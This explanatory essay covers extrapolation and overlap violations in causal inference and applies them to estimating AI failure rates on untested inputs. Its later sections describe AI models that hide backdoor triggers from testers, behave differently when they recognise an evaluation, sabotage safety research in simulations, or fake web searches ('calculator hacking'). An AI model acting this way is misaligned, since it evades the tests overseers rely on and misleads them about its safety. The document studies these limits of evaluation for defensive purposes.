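Wider intervals improve on the standard formula, but the rate at which they widen is a convention. That rate also depends on the unit of measurement, because the rule adds a range to a variance, which is in squared units. The method also appears to draw the extra noise separately for each county, so much of it cancels in the average. If the trend changes outside the covered region, the errors may all have the same sign, in which case they would not cancel.

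Simulations show that the intervals can be too narrow. When Nethery and colleagues used an incorrect model for the propensity score, their 95% intervals contained the true average effect 62% of the time with a small uncovered region and 35% of the time with a large one. Intervals from the trees alone contained it only 12% and 1% of the time. Individual estimates can also be poor even when the average is accurate. In a simulated dataset in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021), the spline method estimated the average effect well, but its estimates for individuals ranged from −0.36 to 4.98 when the true effect was about 2 for everyone.

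Nethery and colleagues intend the method only for practical violations of overlap, and a researcher cannot confirm from the data alone that a violation is of this kind.

### Filling the gap with outside knowledge

Zivich and colleagues estimate the effect from data in the covered region and from a second model in the uncovered region. They build the second model from other trials, laboratory studies or expert opinion. It might simulate a mechanism step by step. For example, it could predict whether women would take a test for sexually transmitted infections by combining the chance of reading a text message with the chance of then ordering a kit or travelling to a clinic.

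Zivich and colleagues used data from a trial that texted people an offer of either a self-sampling kit to order online or a visit to a walk-in clinic. They kept only the 1,016 men. Of the men offered a kit, 53% got tested within six weeks, compared with 21% of those offered a visit. They then estimated the effect for an invented clinic where 57% of patients were women. Because the trial had included women, they could compare the results with the effect estimated from the full data.

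The second model was simpler than a step-by-step simulation and had only two numbers, one for how women's testing differed from men's under the walk-in offer and one for how much the effect of the kits differed. To represent good outside knowledge, Zivich and colleagues took these numbers from the full trial. If we ignore age, their figures imply that kits raise testing by about 32 percentage points among men and 16 among women, or 23 for the clinic as a whole. Applying the men's result to everyone would therefore overstate the benefit by about nine points. Reversing the sign of both numbers, as an example of bad outside knowledge, raises the estimate for the whole clinic to about 41 points.

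A simulation with a true effect of 0.217 shows how the intervals behave. The table gives results for trials of 1,000 people.

| Assumption about women | Average error | Average interval width | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as men, with certainty | 0.105 | 0.111 | 4% |
| Probably similar to men, with wide uncertainty | 0.078 | 0.430 | 100% |
| Accurate outside estimates | −0.002 | 0.168 | 98% |
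| The same estimates with signs reversed | 0.205 | 0.163 | 0% |

Intervals based on accurate outside knowledge and those based on wrong outside knowledge had almost the same width, so a researcher cannot tell from the width which kind of knowledge they have. The accurate estimates came from a second simulated trial of 2,000 people that included women. A real researcher with access to such a trial would have almost no overlap problem. The second row is probably closer to normal practice, and its intervals are nearly four times as wide as those in the first row.

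Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, extend the method to trials that exclude part of the range of a continuous variable. For example, a trial might enrol only people with HIV whose CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, is 300 or less. In one simulated scenario, treatment raises a man's later CD4 count by 70 plus 0.2 times his initial count, for initial counts up to 300. The benefit stays at 130 for initial counts between 300 and 800 and falls above that. A straight line fitted to the trial could be exactly right for everyone enrolled, but at an initial count of 800 it would predict a benefit of 230 instead of 130.

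Ordinary extrapolation is a special case of this method in which the second model adds a correction of exactly zero, with certainty. Zivich and colleagues use this to answer the objection that outside knowledge is too weak to build a second model. They argue that such weak knowledge can't justify certainty that the correction is zero either. A researcher who favours the fitted line can keep zero as the most likely correction and allow for others. This argument succeeds against a bare point estimate, but the researcher still has to justify how wide a range of corrections to allow.

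### A fitted curve for the untested 5%

Suppose the developer gives every kind of input a difficulty score. The tested kinds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the untested kinds all score 2. A model with a constant failure rate of 0.1% fits the tests and implies that the overall failure rate in deployment is also 0.1%.

Another model puts the failure rate at difficulty x at

0.001 + 0.01 × x(x − 0.5)(x − 1).

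On the tested kinds, the second model has the same average failure rate as the constant model, 0.1%, and the two never differ by more than 0.05 percentage points, so telling them apart would take tens of thousands of tests. But at difficulty 2, the second model predicts a failure rate of 3.1%, which raises the overall rate to 0.25%. Forecasts of rare AI failures from common ones also extend a fitted curve beyond the data, so they need a reason to prefer one curve to another.

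### Errors that multiply over many steps

A model with the correct form can still fail when each prediction builds on another. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn rewards. The task is again to evaluate a policy from records of past actions, but the policy's value is now the total reward it would earn on average over H steps.

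Wang and colleagues assume that the expected future reward of any policy is a linear function of d features of the situation and action, and that the records cover all d features equally well. Every new situation therefore lies in the span of the recorded ones. Under these generous assumptions, ordinary regression works well for a single step. But with H steps, any method may need a number of records that grows at least in proportion to (d/2)^H. With eight features, (d/2)^H is about a million for ten steps and a trillion for twenty.

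The standard method works backwards, using estimated values at the last step to estimate values at the step before. In Wang and colleagues' example, each step has m = d/2 ordinary situations, which appear in the records, and one special situation, which never does. The special situation's features are the sum of the ordinary situations' features under one of two possible actions, divided by √m. These m situation–action pairs all have the same value v, so the special situation is worth m × v/√m = √m × v. If the estimate of v is too high by ε, the estimate for the special situation is too high by √m × ε.

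The same action in an ordinary situation leads to the special situation at the next step, so the values of these pairs at the earlier step carry the enlarged error. The special situation at that step then multiplies it again. When m is 4, the error doubles with each step back and is about a thousand times as large after ten steps.

A better method cannot avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues compare two versions of the example whose records differ only in the final reward, which is always 1 or −1. In the first version, both values are equally likely and the policy is worth 0. In the second, the recorded reward averages m^(−H/2) and the policy is worth 1. When m is 4 and H is 10, that average is 1/1,024, and distinguishing it from zero takes about a million observations.

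This is a deliberately hard case, and real problems may be much easier. Wang and colleagues identify two conditions, either of which rules out such growth. The first is that the situations the policy meets are close enough to the recorded ones that errors grow little at each step. The second is that any estimate of value that is linear in the features at one step implies a value that is also linear in them at the step before. This is a stronger condition than linearity of the true values, which is not enough because the method works with estimates that contain errors.

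## Sensitivity analysis and decisions when only a range is known

Sensitivity analysis lies between a fitted model, which gives a single answer about the uncovered region, and worst-case bounds, which allow every possible answer. The analyst expresses the untestable assumption as a number, called a sensitivity parameter, and recomputes the conclusion for a series of values. The breakdown value is the value at which the conclusion stops holding. Readers can judge whether the parameter's true value is likely to lie beyond it.

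In the running example, the obvious parameter is u, the failure rate on untested kinds of input. Suppose the developer can tolerate an overall failure rate of 0.5%. The breakdown value solves

0.00095 + 0.05u = 0.005,

which gives u = 0.081. The claim that the model fails in at most 0.5% of uses is therefore true unless the untested kinds fail more than 8.1% of the time, or 81 times as often as the tested kinds.

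| Tolerable overall failure rate | Breakdown value of u | Multiple of the tested rate | Breakdown Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 2.1% | 21 | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | 8.1% | 81 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 18.1% | 181 | 0.9 |
| 6% | None | None | None |

The last column again assumes that untested kinds are on average 0.2 away from the nearest tested kind. If the tolerance is 6%, we don't need to assume anything about u, because the worst case is 5.095%. If the tolerance is 0.1%, the claim fails if the untested kinds are any worse than the tested ones.

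A second parameter can represent doubts about the tested kinds. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) deals with trials whose participants may differ from other people with the same recorded characteristics. The analyst subtracts a chosen amount from the trial's average outcome to account for this difference. Similarly, the developer could suppose that the tested kinds fail k times as often in use as in testing, making the overall rate 0.00095k + 0.05u. With a tolerance of 0.5%, the breakdown value of u falls from 8.1% to 6.2% if k is 2, and to 0.5% if k is 5.

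### Applying a trial's result to a new population

*Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (Lu and Basu, 2024) uses multipliers to extend a trial of treatments for opioid addiction to 166,270 people in American treatment records for 2021. The trial randomly assigned people to methadone or buprenorphine, and 74% of the methadone group completed treatment, compared with 46% of the buprenorphine group.

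About 2% of these people were pregnant or under 18, and the trial had excluded both groups. Lu and Basu classed another 8% as underrepresented, because people like them rarely took part. Among the remaining 90%, they estimated that methadone raised completion by 24.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 18.3 to 31.1.

They then assumed that the effect in the excluded group was k₁ times as large as in the well-represented group, and that the effect in the underrepresented group was k₂ times as large. The overall effect is

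(0.90 + 0.02k₁ + 0.08k₂) × 24.9.

When both multipliers are −4, the overall effect is about 12.5 points, which Lu and Basu found was still significantly above zero. If the multipliers are equal, the breakdown value is −9. That would mean an effect of −224 points in the 10% without overlap, which is impossible because a completion rate cannot fall by more than 100 points. Even a multiplier of −4 means an effect of −99.6 points in that group, so Lu and Basu had in practice calculated the worst case. Worst-case bounds would have been enough to show that methadone does better overall, provided the estimate for the other 90% is sound.

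Multipliers are less helpful when the effect in the covered region is small, because even a large multiple of it is small. A developer whose tests found no failures could not express any positive value of u as a multiple of the tested rate. Lu and Basu also describe multiplying a model's predictions for the missing groups, such as their predictions for under-18s based on the outcomes of 18- to 20-year-olds. This helps if the predictions are not also close to zero.

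### Measuring what trimming leaves out

Researchers who trim their sample can use the same approach to see how much the dropped cases might matter. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* splits the average effect into contributions from the covered and uncovered regions. It uses a standard confidence interval for the covered region and a Lipschitz condition for the uncovered one. If each region has a 97.5% interval, adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives a 95% interval for the whole effect. The analyst raises the Lipschitz constant until this interval no longer supports the finding, then compares that constant with the slopes in the covered region.

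The paper tests this on data from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people bonuses for finding work. The full experimental data give an effect of −0.2 on the logarithm of time out of work, or roughly 18% less time. The paper then simulates observational datasets in which people with unusually high or low estimated effects had almost no chance of treatment. Trimming therefore removes the people whose effects differ most from the average.

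As the uncovered region grew, the trimmed estimate's intervals missed the true effect more often. A Lipschitz constant of 0.32, taken from the 95th percentile of slopes in the covered region, gave an interval that contained the uncovered region's true contribution in all 100 runs. The combined interval was also reliable, though wider than the trimmed one.

The width of the interval for the uncovered region does not depend on the outcomes, so researchers can calculate in advance which new data would narrow it most. In one simulation, a covariate ran from 0 to 1, and overlap was poor between 0.4 and 0.6 and within 0.1 of either end. Under the weakest smoothness assumption, collecting new data in the middle gap left an interval 0.128 wide, while collecting it at the two ends left one 0.043 wide. New data in the middle narrow the interval less because that gap already has data on both sides.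 For an AI developer, this suggests testing the kinds of input that are farthest from those already tested.

### Calibrating against deviations in the data

A breakdown value is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as large. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) provides a benchmark for difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in an outcome among treated people with the change among untreated people. The comparison is valid if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can't check this assumption after treatment starts, because they no longer observe the treated group's outcomes without treatment. But they can see how far the trends differed beforehand, and the paper uses that difference as its benchmark.

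Many researchers test for differences in trends before treatment and assume parallel trends if they find none. These tests can easily miss differences large enough to matter. Rambachan and Roth instead assume that the difference in trends between consecutive periods after treatment is at most M times the largest such difference before treatment. They suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when the numbers of periods before and after treatment are similar. Their approach builds on Manski and Pepper's work on right-to-carry gun laws, which used the largest earlier violation to set the limit.

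Suppose that some states subsidise health insurance, and that coverage rises by 6 percentage points more there than in other states in the first year. In earlier years, the gap between the two groups of states never changed by more than 2 points. Ignoring sampling error, the effect in the first year lies between 6 − 2M and 6 + 2M. With M = 1, it is between 4 and 8 points, and the breakdown value for a positive effect is 3. If the estimate is still 6 points in the second year, the breakdown value for that year is only 1.5, because the trends have had two years to diverge.

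The largest earlier difference may be a poor guide if the groups were drifting apart steadily. For such cases, Rambachan and Roth offer another assumption that limits how much the slope of the difference can change between periods. A limit of zero means the earlier trend continues in a straight line. Their confidence intervals also allow for error in measuring the earlier trends, which the calculation above leaves out.

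A developer could calibrate u in a similar way. Suppose the tested kinds fail 0.1% of the time on average, but the worst of them fails 0.4% of the time. The largest deviation from the average is then 0.3 percentage points. To reach the breakdown value of 8.1%, the untested kinds would have to deviate by 8 points, or about 27 times as much. If every tested kind failed at the same rate, there would be no deviation to use as a benchmark.

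### Is the plausible range just another guess?

Critics can object that sensitivity analysis only replaces a guess about the failure rate on untested inputs with a guess about how high that rate could plausibly be. Calibration doesn't remove the problem, because a benchmark from the covered region is informative only if the uncovered region is similar enough. There is no general reason why deviations there should be at most one, three or 27 times as large as those in the data.

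Experience with calibration supports the objection. In the Pennsylvania data, the 80th percentile of slopes gave an interval that contained the uncovered region's true contribution. In an invented dataset in the same paper, constants near the 80th percentile could understate the uncertainty, and the researchers needed the 95th percentile for reliable results. They could tell which percentile was adequate only because they knew the truth in both cases. The choice of scale can also affect how reassuring a result looks. A model that fails on about one untested input in 12 may not be surprising if nobody tested those inputs because they were unusual, but the same rate sounds remote when described as "81 times the tested rate".

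Someone does have to judge which range is plausible, as the objection says, but calculating a breakdown value doesn't require that judgement, and people who disagree about the range can all use the same result. Often they won't need to settle their disagreement. Overturning the methadone result would take an effect of −224 points, which nobody can believe. But if a modest limit on how fast outcomes can change is enough to undermine a finding, as in the pesticide study, almost anyone would call the finding fragile. Between these extremes, the conclusion depends on a judgement that the data cannot settle. The developer's 8.1% seems to be such a case, at least until somebody can explain why some inputs went untested.

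### Priors that data cannot revise

Bayesian methods replace the range of plausible values with a prior, a probability distribution over those values. *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) applies this approach to the problem that Rambachan and Roth address with bounds. A prior can include information that a range leaves out, such as a developer's belief that a 90% failure rate on untested inputs is possible but very unlikely.

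Usually, data gradually correct a bad prior. Here they can't correct all of it. Let θ be everything that unlimited data would determine, such as the failure rates on tested kinds, and let D be the data. The probability of D depends on θ but not separately on u, so Bayes' rule gives

p(θ, u | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ) × p(u | θ).

Dividing by the updated distribution of θ leaves

p(u | θ, D) = p(u | θ).

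The data can change beliefs about θ, and therefore beliefs about u if the prior links the two. Once θ is known, more data of the same kind cannot change beliefs about u.

Suppose one developer thinks there is a 10% chance that untested kinds fail 20% of the time, and a 90% chance that they fail at the tested rate of 0.1%. A colleague considers the same two possibilities but puts the chance of the 20% failure rate at 30%. The first developer then believes there is a 10% chance that the overall failure rate is above 0.5%, and the colleague believes there is a 30% chance. Both already know the failure rate on tested kinds exactly, so a million more tests on those kinds would not change either probability.

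Choosing a prior that looks neutral does not solve this. If every value of u between 0% and 100% is equally likely, the expected overall failure rate is 2.6%. If instead the logarithm of u is uniformly distributed, with u between 0.01% and 100%, the expected rate is 0.64%. Someone could reasonably call either prior uninformative, but the first gives an expected rate about four times as high as the second. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from data, but here that would mean assuming that untested kinds come from the same distribution as tested ones.

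### Two rules for acting on a range

The developer may have to decide before anyone can narrow the range. Suppose that each input the model serves is worth 1, each failure costs 100, and an input that the model does not serve is worth nothing. The worst-case range for the overall failure rate p is again 0.095% to 5.095%. If the developer lets the model serve a randomly chosen share s of traffic, the average payoff per input is

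s × (1 − 100p).

Serving is worthwhile if p is below 1%, but the range includes values on both sides.

Under maximin, the decision-maker chooses the option with the best worst case. The worst case for any s is p = 5.095%, where the payoff is −4.095s. This payoff is highest when s is zero, so the maximin choice is to withhold the system.

Minimax regret considers how much better the developer could have done by knowing p. If p is below 1%, the best choice would have been to serve everything, so the regret is (1 − s) × (1 − 100p). This is largest at the lowest failure rate, where it equals 0.905(1 − s). If p is above 1%, the best choice would have been to withhold the system, and the regret is at most 4.095s. Serving more traffic reduces the first figure and increases the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

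0.905(1 − s) = 4.095s, which gives s = 0.905/5 = 0.181.

Minimax regret therefore serves about 18% of traffic.

| Share served | Payoff if p is 0.095% | Payoff if p is 5.095% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.905 |
| 18.1% | 0.164 | −0.741 | 0.741 |
| 100% | 0.905 | −4.095 | 4.095 |

The share of 18.1% is also the breakdown value of u for a tolerance of 1%, because both numbers measure how far along the range the break-even failure rate lies.

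Maximin can seem too cautious because it ignores possible gains. If the highest possible failure rate were 1.01%, a decision-maker using maximin would still withhold the system to avoid a possible average loss of 0.01, although the gain could be as high as 0.905. Under minimax regret, the system would serve about 99% of traffic.

But minimax regret is odd too, because an option the developer rejects can affect the choice between the others. Suppose the model must serve either every input or none. The largest regret is 4.095 for serving every input and 0.905 for serving none, so a developer following the rule withholds the model. Now add another product, worth 6 per input at the lowest failure rate and −10 at the highest. The largest regret becomes 6 for serving none, 5.095 for serving every input with the original model, and 10 for the new product. The developer still rejects the new product,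 but now serves every input with the original model.

A Bayesian developer would avoid this by choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. If the prior gives a 10% chance that untested kinds fail 20% of the time, the expected overall failure rate is about 0.2%, and the developer would serve everything. If the prior treats all values of u as equally likely, the expected rate is 2.6%, and the developer would withhold the system. The choice therefore depends on the part of the prior that the data cannot revise.

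All three calculations assume that tested and untested kinds of input can't be told apart. With a perfect filter for untested kinds, the model could serve only the tested 95% of traffic, for a guaranteed payoff of 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855 per input. Under both maximin and minimax regret, the model would serve all of the tested traffic. It would serve none of the untested inputs under maximin and 1% of them under minimax regret. Serving even a small share of untested inputs would also provide data on u if somebody checked the results, an advantage of partial release that the calculations above leave out.

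### A risk score with no overlap

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applies maximin to a rule that helps American judges decide whether to release people before trial. The rule adds up points for factors such as earlier convictions, and flags anyone with four or more points as at higher risk of committing a violent crime. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen 948 of 1,891 cases, but the points always determined the flag. There are therefore no data on how people with four points would have fared if the judge had seen an assessment without a flag, or how people with three points would have fared if the judge had seen one with a flag.

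Ben-Michael and colleagues assume a limit on how much the effect of providing the assessment can change with each additional point, separately for people with and without a flag. They set each limit at three times the largest difference between neighbouring estimates. For people without a flag, the limit is 4.7 percentage points per point. For people with a flag, the estimates jumped sharply between five and six points, so the limit is 130 percentage points per point, which rules out almost nothing. The data therefore provide some information about removing flags but almost none about adding them.

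They then look for the threshold with the best worst-case result, setting the loss from a flag at 1. If the loss from a violent crime is between 1 and 11, the best threshold is six points instead of four, which would remove 95% of flags. At 11 or more, the method keeps the existing threshold. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that this pattern is robust to the choice of multiplier and confidence level. But when they attach the loss to judges' decisions to require cash bail instead of to the flag, they find no change that is safe once they allow for sampling error.

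The method returns to the existing rule because researchers can estimate its results without extrapolation. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that maximin here is the same as minimising the worst-case regret relative to the existing rule. The regret that led the developer to serve 18% of traffic was instead relative to the best possible choice. If the assumed limits are correct, and ignoring sampling error, the chosen rule is never worse on average than the existing one, though it may be worse for some groups. It may also miss improvements. In an invented example, the safe rule improved outcomes by 2.5%, while the best possible rule would have improved them by 4.2%.

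Keeping the existing rule means only that the data and assumptions cannot rule out that a change would make things worse, which is not evidence that the existing rule is good. In the earlier comparison with an old system that fails 2% of the time, a developer using the same decision criterion would keep the old system under worst-case bounds but replace it under a Lipschitz constant of 0.1.

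## Whether tests can reach the inputs that matter

The developer in the running example can test the inputs that haven't been tested yet. They can run the model on any input that someone can write down, as often as they like, and a bad answer in a test usually harms nobody. Medical researchers often lack this option. For example, doctors cannot withhold a transplant from a critical patient just to see what happens.

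Suppose the developer draws 3,000 random inputs from the untested 5% of deployment, and the model fails on none of them. The developer can then be 95% confident that u, the failure rate on those inputs, is at most about 0.1%. The upper limit on the overall failure rate falls from 5.095% to 0.1%, without any assumption about how failure rates change from one kind of input to another. When the untested inputs are this easy to test, there is little reason to debate which Lipschitz constant to assume. But some inputs are hard to cover even with a large budget.

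### Inputs that stay uncovered

Some inputs are too rare to turn up in a random sample of tests but may be common for particular users. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. Someone who drives only in a snowy region would encounter snow on nearly every trip.

Other inputs never occur to the testers. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the model wrote code that deleted entire rows. Any tester could have written that request if they had thought of it, but the mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained.

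Long conversations are also hard to test because the model's input includes everything said so far, so the number of possible inputs multiplies with every turn. If a user could reply in ten importantly different ways each time, a conversation with 20 replies could go 10²⁰ ways. The surrounding software matters too. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compares two medical services built on the same model. One passes a patient's question straight to the model, and the other makes the model ask about medications and allergies first. Testing the model alone cannot show how these services differ.

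Finally, some situations are too dangerous to stage, such as giving an untrusted model real control over a power grid.

### How many tests rule out a rare failure

If a model fails on a random input with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

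Srivastava calculates that 2,996 tests give a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, and 4,606 tests give a 99% chance. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests if none fail, and about 4.7 million if one does. After n tests with no observed failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, but it doubles to 6/n if the grader misses half of the failures.

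Three million tests may be practical if each is a short question that software can mark. If each is a task that takes the model a day, they add up to more than 8,000 years of running time, although many can run at once. This is one reason to try to forecast rare failures from common ones.

The rule applies only to random draws from the deployment distribution. Passing 3,000 handwritten tests does not put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in deployment unless we assume something about how those tests compare with deployment inputs. For example, the bound still holds if the tests are harder than ordinary use and the system fails at least as often on harder inputs.

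Testers need far fewer than three million tests if they know which kind of input causes failures. Suppose that all failures come from one kind of input, which makes up one in 10,000 uses. If the model passes 300 random tests of that kind, its failure rate there is at most about 1%, so it fails at most about once in a million uses overall. Rarity is therefore mainly a problem when nobody knows which rare inputs are dangerous.

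### Two models with the same test results

Running more random tests does not help with inputs that the tests can never draw. Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (ICML 2026) makes this precise for AI agents. A history is everything that has happened in an interaction so far.

Suppose deployment includes a set B of histories that the evaluator never reaches. For any safe policy, we can construct another that copies it on every history the evaluator can reach but fails on B. Both policies produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities during evaluation, so any procedure based only on transcripts will certify the unsafe policy exactly as often as the safe one. If the evaluator does reach B, but only with probability ε per episode, the number of episodes needed to detect the difference reliably grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, consistent with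 the counting argument above.

*agent-risk* (2026) derives the same worst-case range as in the running example, provided the developer records everything that affects the agent's behaviour except chance.

Liu concludes that test results can certify a deployment only if something links the tested histories to those in deployment. The link could be a restriction on how the policy can vary, or trusted evidence other than the policy's behaviour. Liu also lists expanding the tests to reach more histories, though that is better described as increasing coverage than as making a bridge assumption.

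### How large the error must be

Srivastava asks how accurately anyone can estimate a failure rate when a model may contain a hidden trigger. When the trigger is inactive, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. At most a share ε of test inputs activate it, compared with at least a share δ of deployment inputs. Let L be the difference in average loss between inputs that activate the trigger and those that don't. After m random tests, any method of estimation has an average error of at least

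(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the safe model or the one with the trigger. The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that no test activates the trigger. When that happens, the tester cannot tell apart two models whose true losses differ by at least δL, and an estimate close to one must be far from the other.

In the running example, δ is 0.05, ε is zero and L is about 1, so the error is at least 1.25 percentage points however many tests the developer runs. This adds little to the worst-case bounds, which already leave a range five points wide. The formula is more informative when tests occasionally activate the trigger. If one test input in 10,000 activates it, the minimum error is still 1.13 points after 1,000 tests but falls to 0.06 after 30,000.

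Testers might hope to do better by choosing each input in light of earlier answers. To rule this out, Srivastava scatters the triggers so thoroughly that every input a tester could choose has the same chance ε of being one. The minimum error is then

(εL/4) × (1 − mε).

This formula has ε where the earlier one has δ, because triggers scattered in this way are on average as rare in deployment as in testing. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed error is less than one in four million, which few developers would worry about.

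Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that testers can't find but users encounter constantly. The model misbehaves only when its input contains a valid secret code, which someone in deployment can produce but the testers can't. Every deployment input could then be a trigger. This is a reasonable way to represent deliberate sabotage, but it requires someone to supply the codes. It also assumes that the testers have no deployment inputs, since replaying even one recorded input would reveal the failure.

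Another theorem in the paper assumes that testers can access the model's internals through a probe that imperfectly detects whether the trigger is active. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggered and other inputs, and the testers want to be 95% confident of estimating the deployment loss to within one percentage point. By Srivastava's formula, about 1.5 million deployment inputs and as many test inputs are enough. But testers with random deployment inputs could run the model on them and count the failures, and they would need only about 18,000 inputs. The result therefore depends mostly on being able to sample from deployment. The proof also seems to have a gap, because it estimates the harm done by triggered inputs from test data that may contain none. Internals may still be valuable evidence, but this theorem does not establish that they can replace coverage.

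### Which models are possible?

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats the same difficulty as a failure of identification. The question is whether test results can reveal how a model would behave across all possible interactions. The theorem assumes that testers observe a finite set of histories, that a model's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being tested, and that two possible models agree on all the tested histories but differ elsewhere. No behavioural test can then distinguish the two models.

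The last assumption is close to the conclusion itself, and Santos-Grueiro says that the theorem is not a universal impossibility result. The assumption is still worth taking seriously, as an invented example shows. An agent has to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails mark the safe crossing in all 1,000 test maps but are missing from half of the maps in deployment. An agent that always avoids lava passes every test, but so do an agent that gets lost without guardrails and one that takes a short cut through the lava wherever guardrails are sparse.

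All these arguments work only if the unsafe model is possible. It certainly is if a model can be any function from inputs to outputs, but training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. The same weights determine a model's behaviour on tested and untested inputs, so changing its behaviour on one often changes its behaviour on the other. Srivastava notes that the bounds are for worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. Santos-Grueiro did fine-tune a small language model that complied when its prompt clearly indicated an evaluation and behaved differently when the indication was less explicit. This shows that such models are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

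A developer can reasonably doubt that their own model behaves safely on the tests but unsafely elsewhere. That doubt is a bridge assumption, and the test results cannot support it, because such a model would have produced the same results. Passing is even weaker evidence if the developer kept retraining the model until it passed, since retraining may have fixed the underlying fault or only the behaviour that the tests measured.

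More encouragingly, Santos-Grueiro also proves that a model can behave differently in testing and deployment only to the extent that its inputs differ between them. If the inputs carry I nats of information about which setting the model is in, and both settings are equally likely, the probability of any particular behaviour differs between settings by at most √(2I). A cue that fully reveals the setting carries about 0.69 nats. The bound guarantees that failure rates differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points only if the inputs carry at most 0.0000005 nats, so tests would have to be extremely realistic.

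### Tests have to be harmless

Tests are hardest to make realistic where failures matter most. A useful deployment often gives a model the power to cause damage, for example by letting it make payments or change live software, but a test must not give it that power. Tests therefore exclude, by design, situations in which the model could cause serious harm. Some AI safety researchers call this problem the safe-to-dangerous shift. It resembles a structural violation of overlap in medicine.

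Testers usually respond with simulations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. This could be enough in principle, because overlap concerns a model's inputs, not the consequences of its outputs. If a simulation gave the model the same inputs it would receive in a dangerous deployment, the harmless test would cover the dangerous case.

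Simulations differ from reality, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evaluation Differential* that an average test score cannot reveal such a difference, because models with the same average may vary in how much their behaviour depends on the setting.

Testers could check whether a model can distinguish a mock test from a mock deployment. But both must be harmless, so this check, like the tests themselves, can't cover situations where real harm is possible. Testers could argue that the mock pair is easier to tell apart than a real test and a real deployment, and then show that the model fails even on the easier task. That argument depends on having found all the important differences between the real pair. One overlooked cue, such as a date that never appears in tests, could make the real pair easy to tell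 apart.

Human red-teamers, who actively look for weaknesses, can help find cues that reveal a test. They take the model's position and try to work out whether they are being tested. If skilled people with plenty of time can't tell, a model with similar abilities probably can't either, but this inference is much weaker for a model that notices patterns people miss. Red-teamers can also search directly for inputs that make a model fail, including cases the original testers didn't think of. However, an unsuccessful search gives no failure rate, because the inputs are not random draws from deployment.

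### Testing on real conversations

Developers with existing users can take test inputs from them. OpenAI described this approach in 2025. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined how well it works. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

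For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before they looked at the rates of disallowed content after release. Among the kinds of content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change in 92% of comparisons, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

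The largest error involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live system. When they removed those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5, so the changing mix of conversations mattered less than the setting in which the model ran.

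Tests taken from conversations are also harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify records as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The 98.9% figure suggests very poor overlap between traditional tests and deployment, by D'Amour and colleagues' argument about guessing. The rates for real and simulated conversations are encouragingly close, but this doesn't establish good overlap, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed.

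Old conversations cover new uses less well. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. A sample of this size has a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. For three recent models, the predictions were within a factor of about three on average. But for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tool use or longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most of the old conversations were short and involved no such tasks.

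Tool use also makes it hard to test a model without causing harm. Williams and colleagues note that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage they want to predict. They therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, giving it a copy of the relevant code and records of earlier tool use. When a model tried to pick the real record from a real and a simulated one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, the figure was 11.6%.

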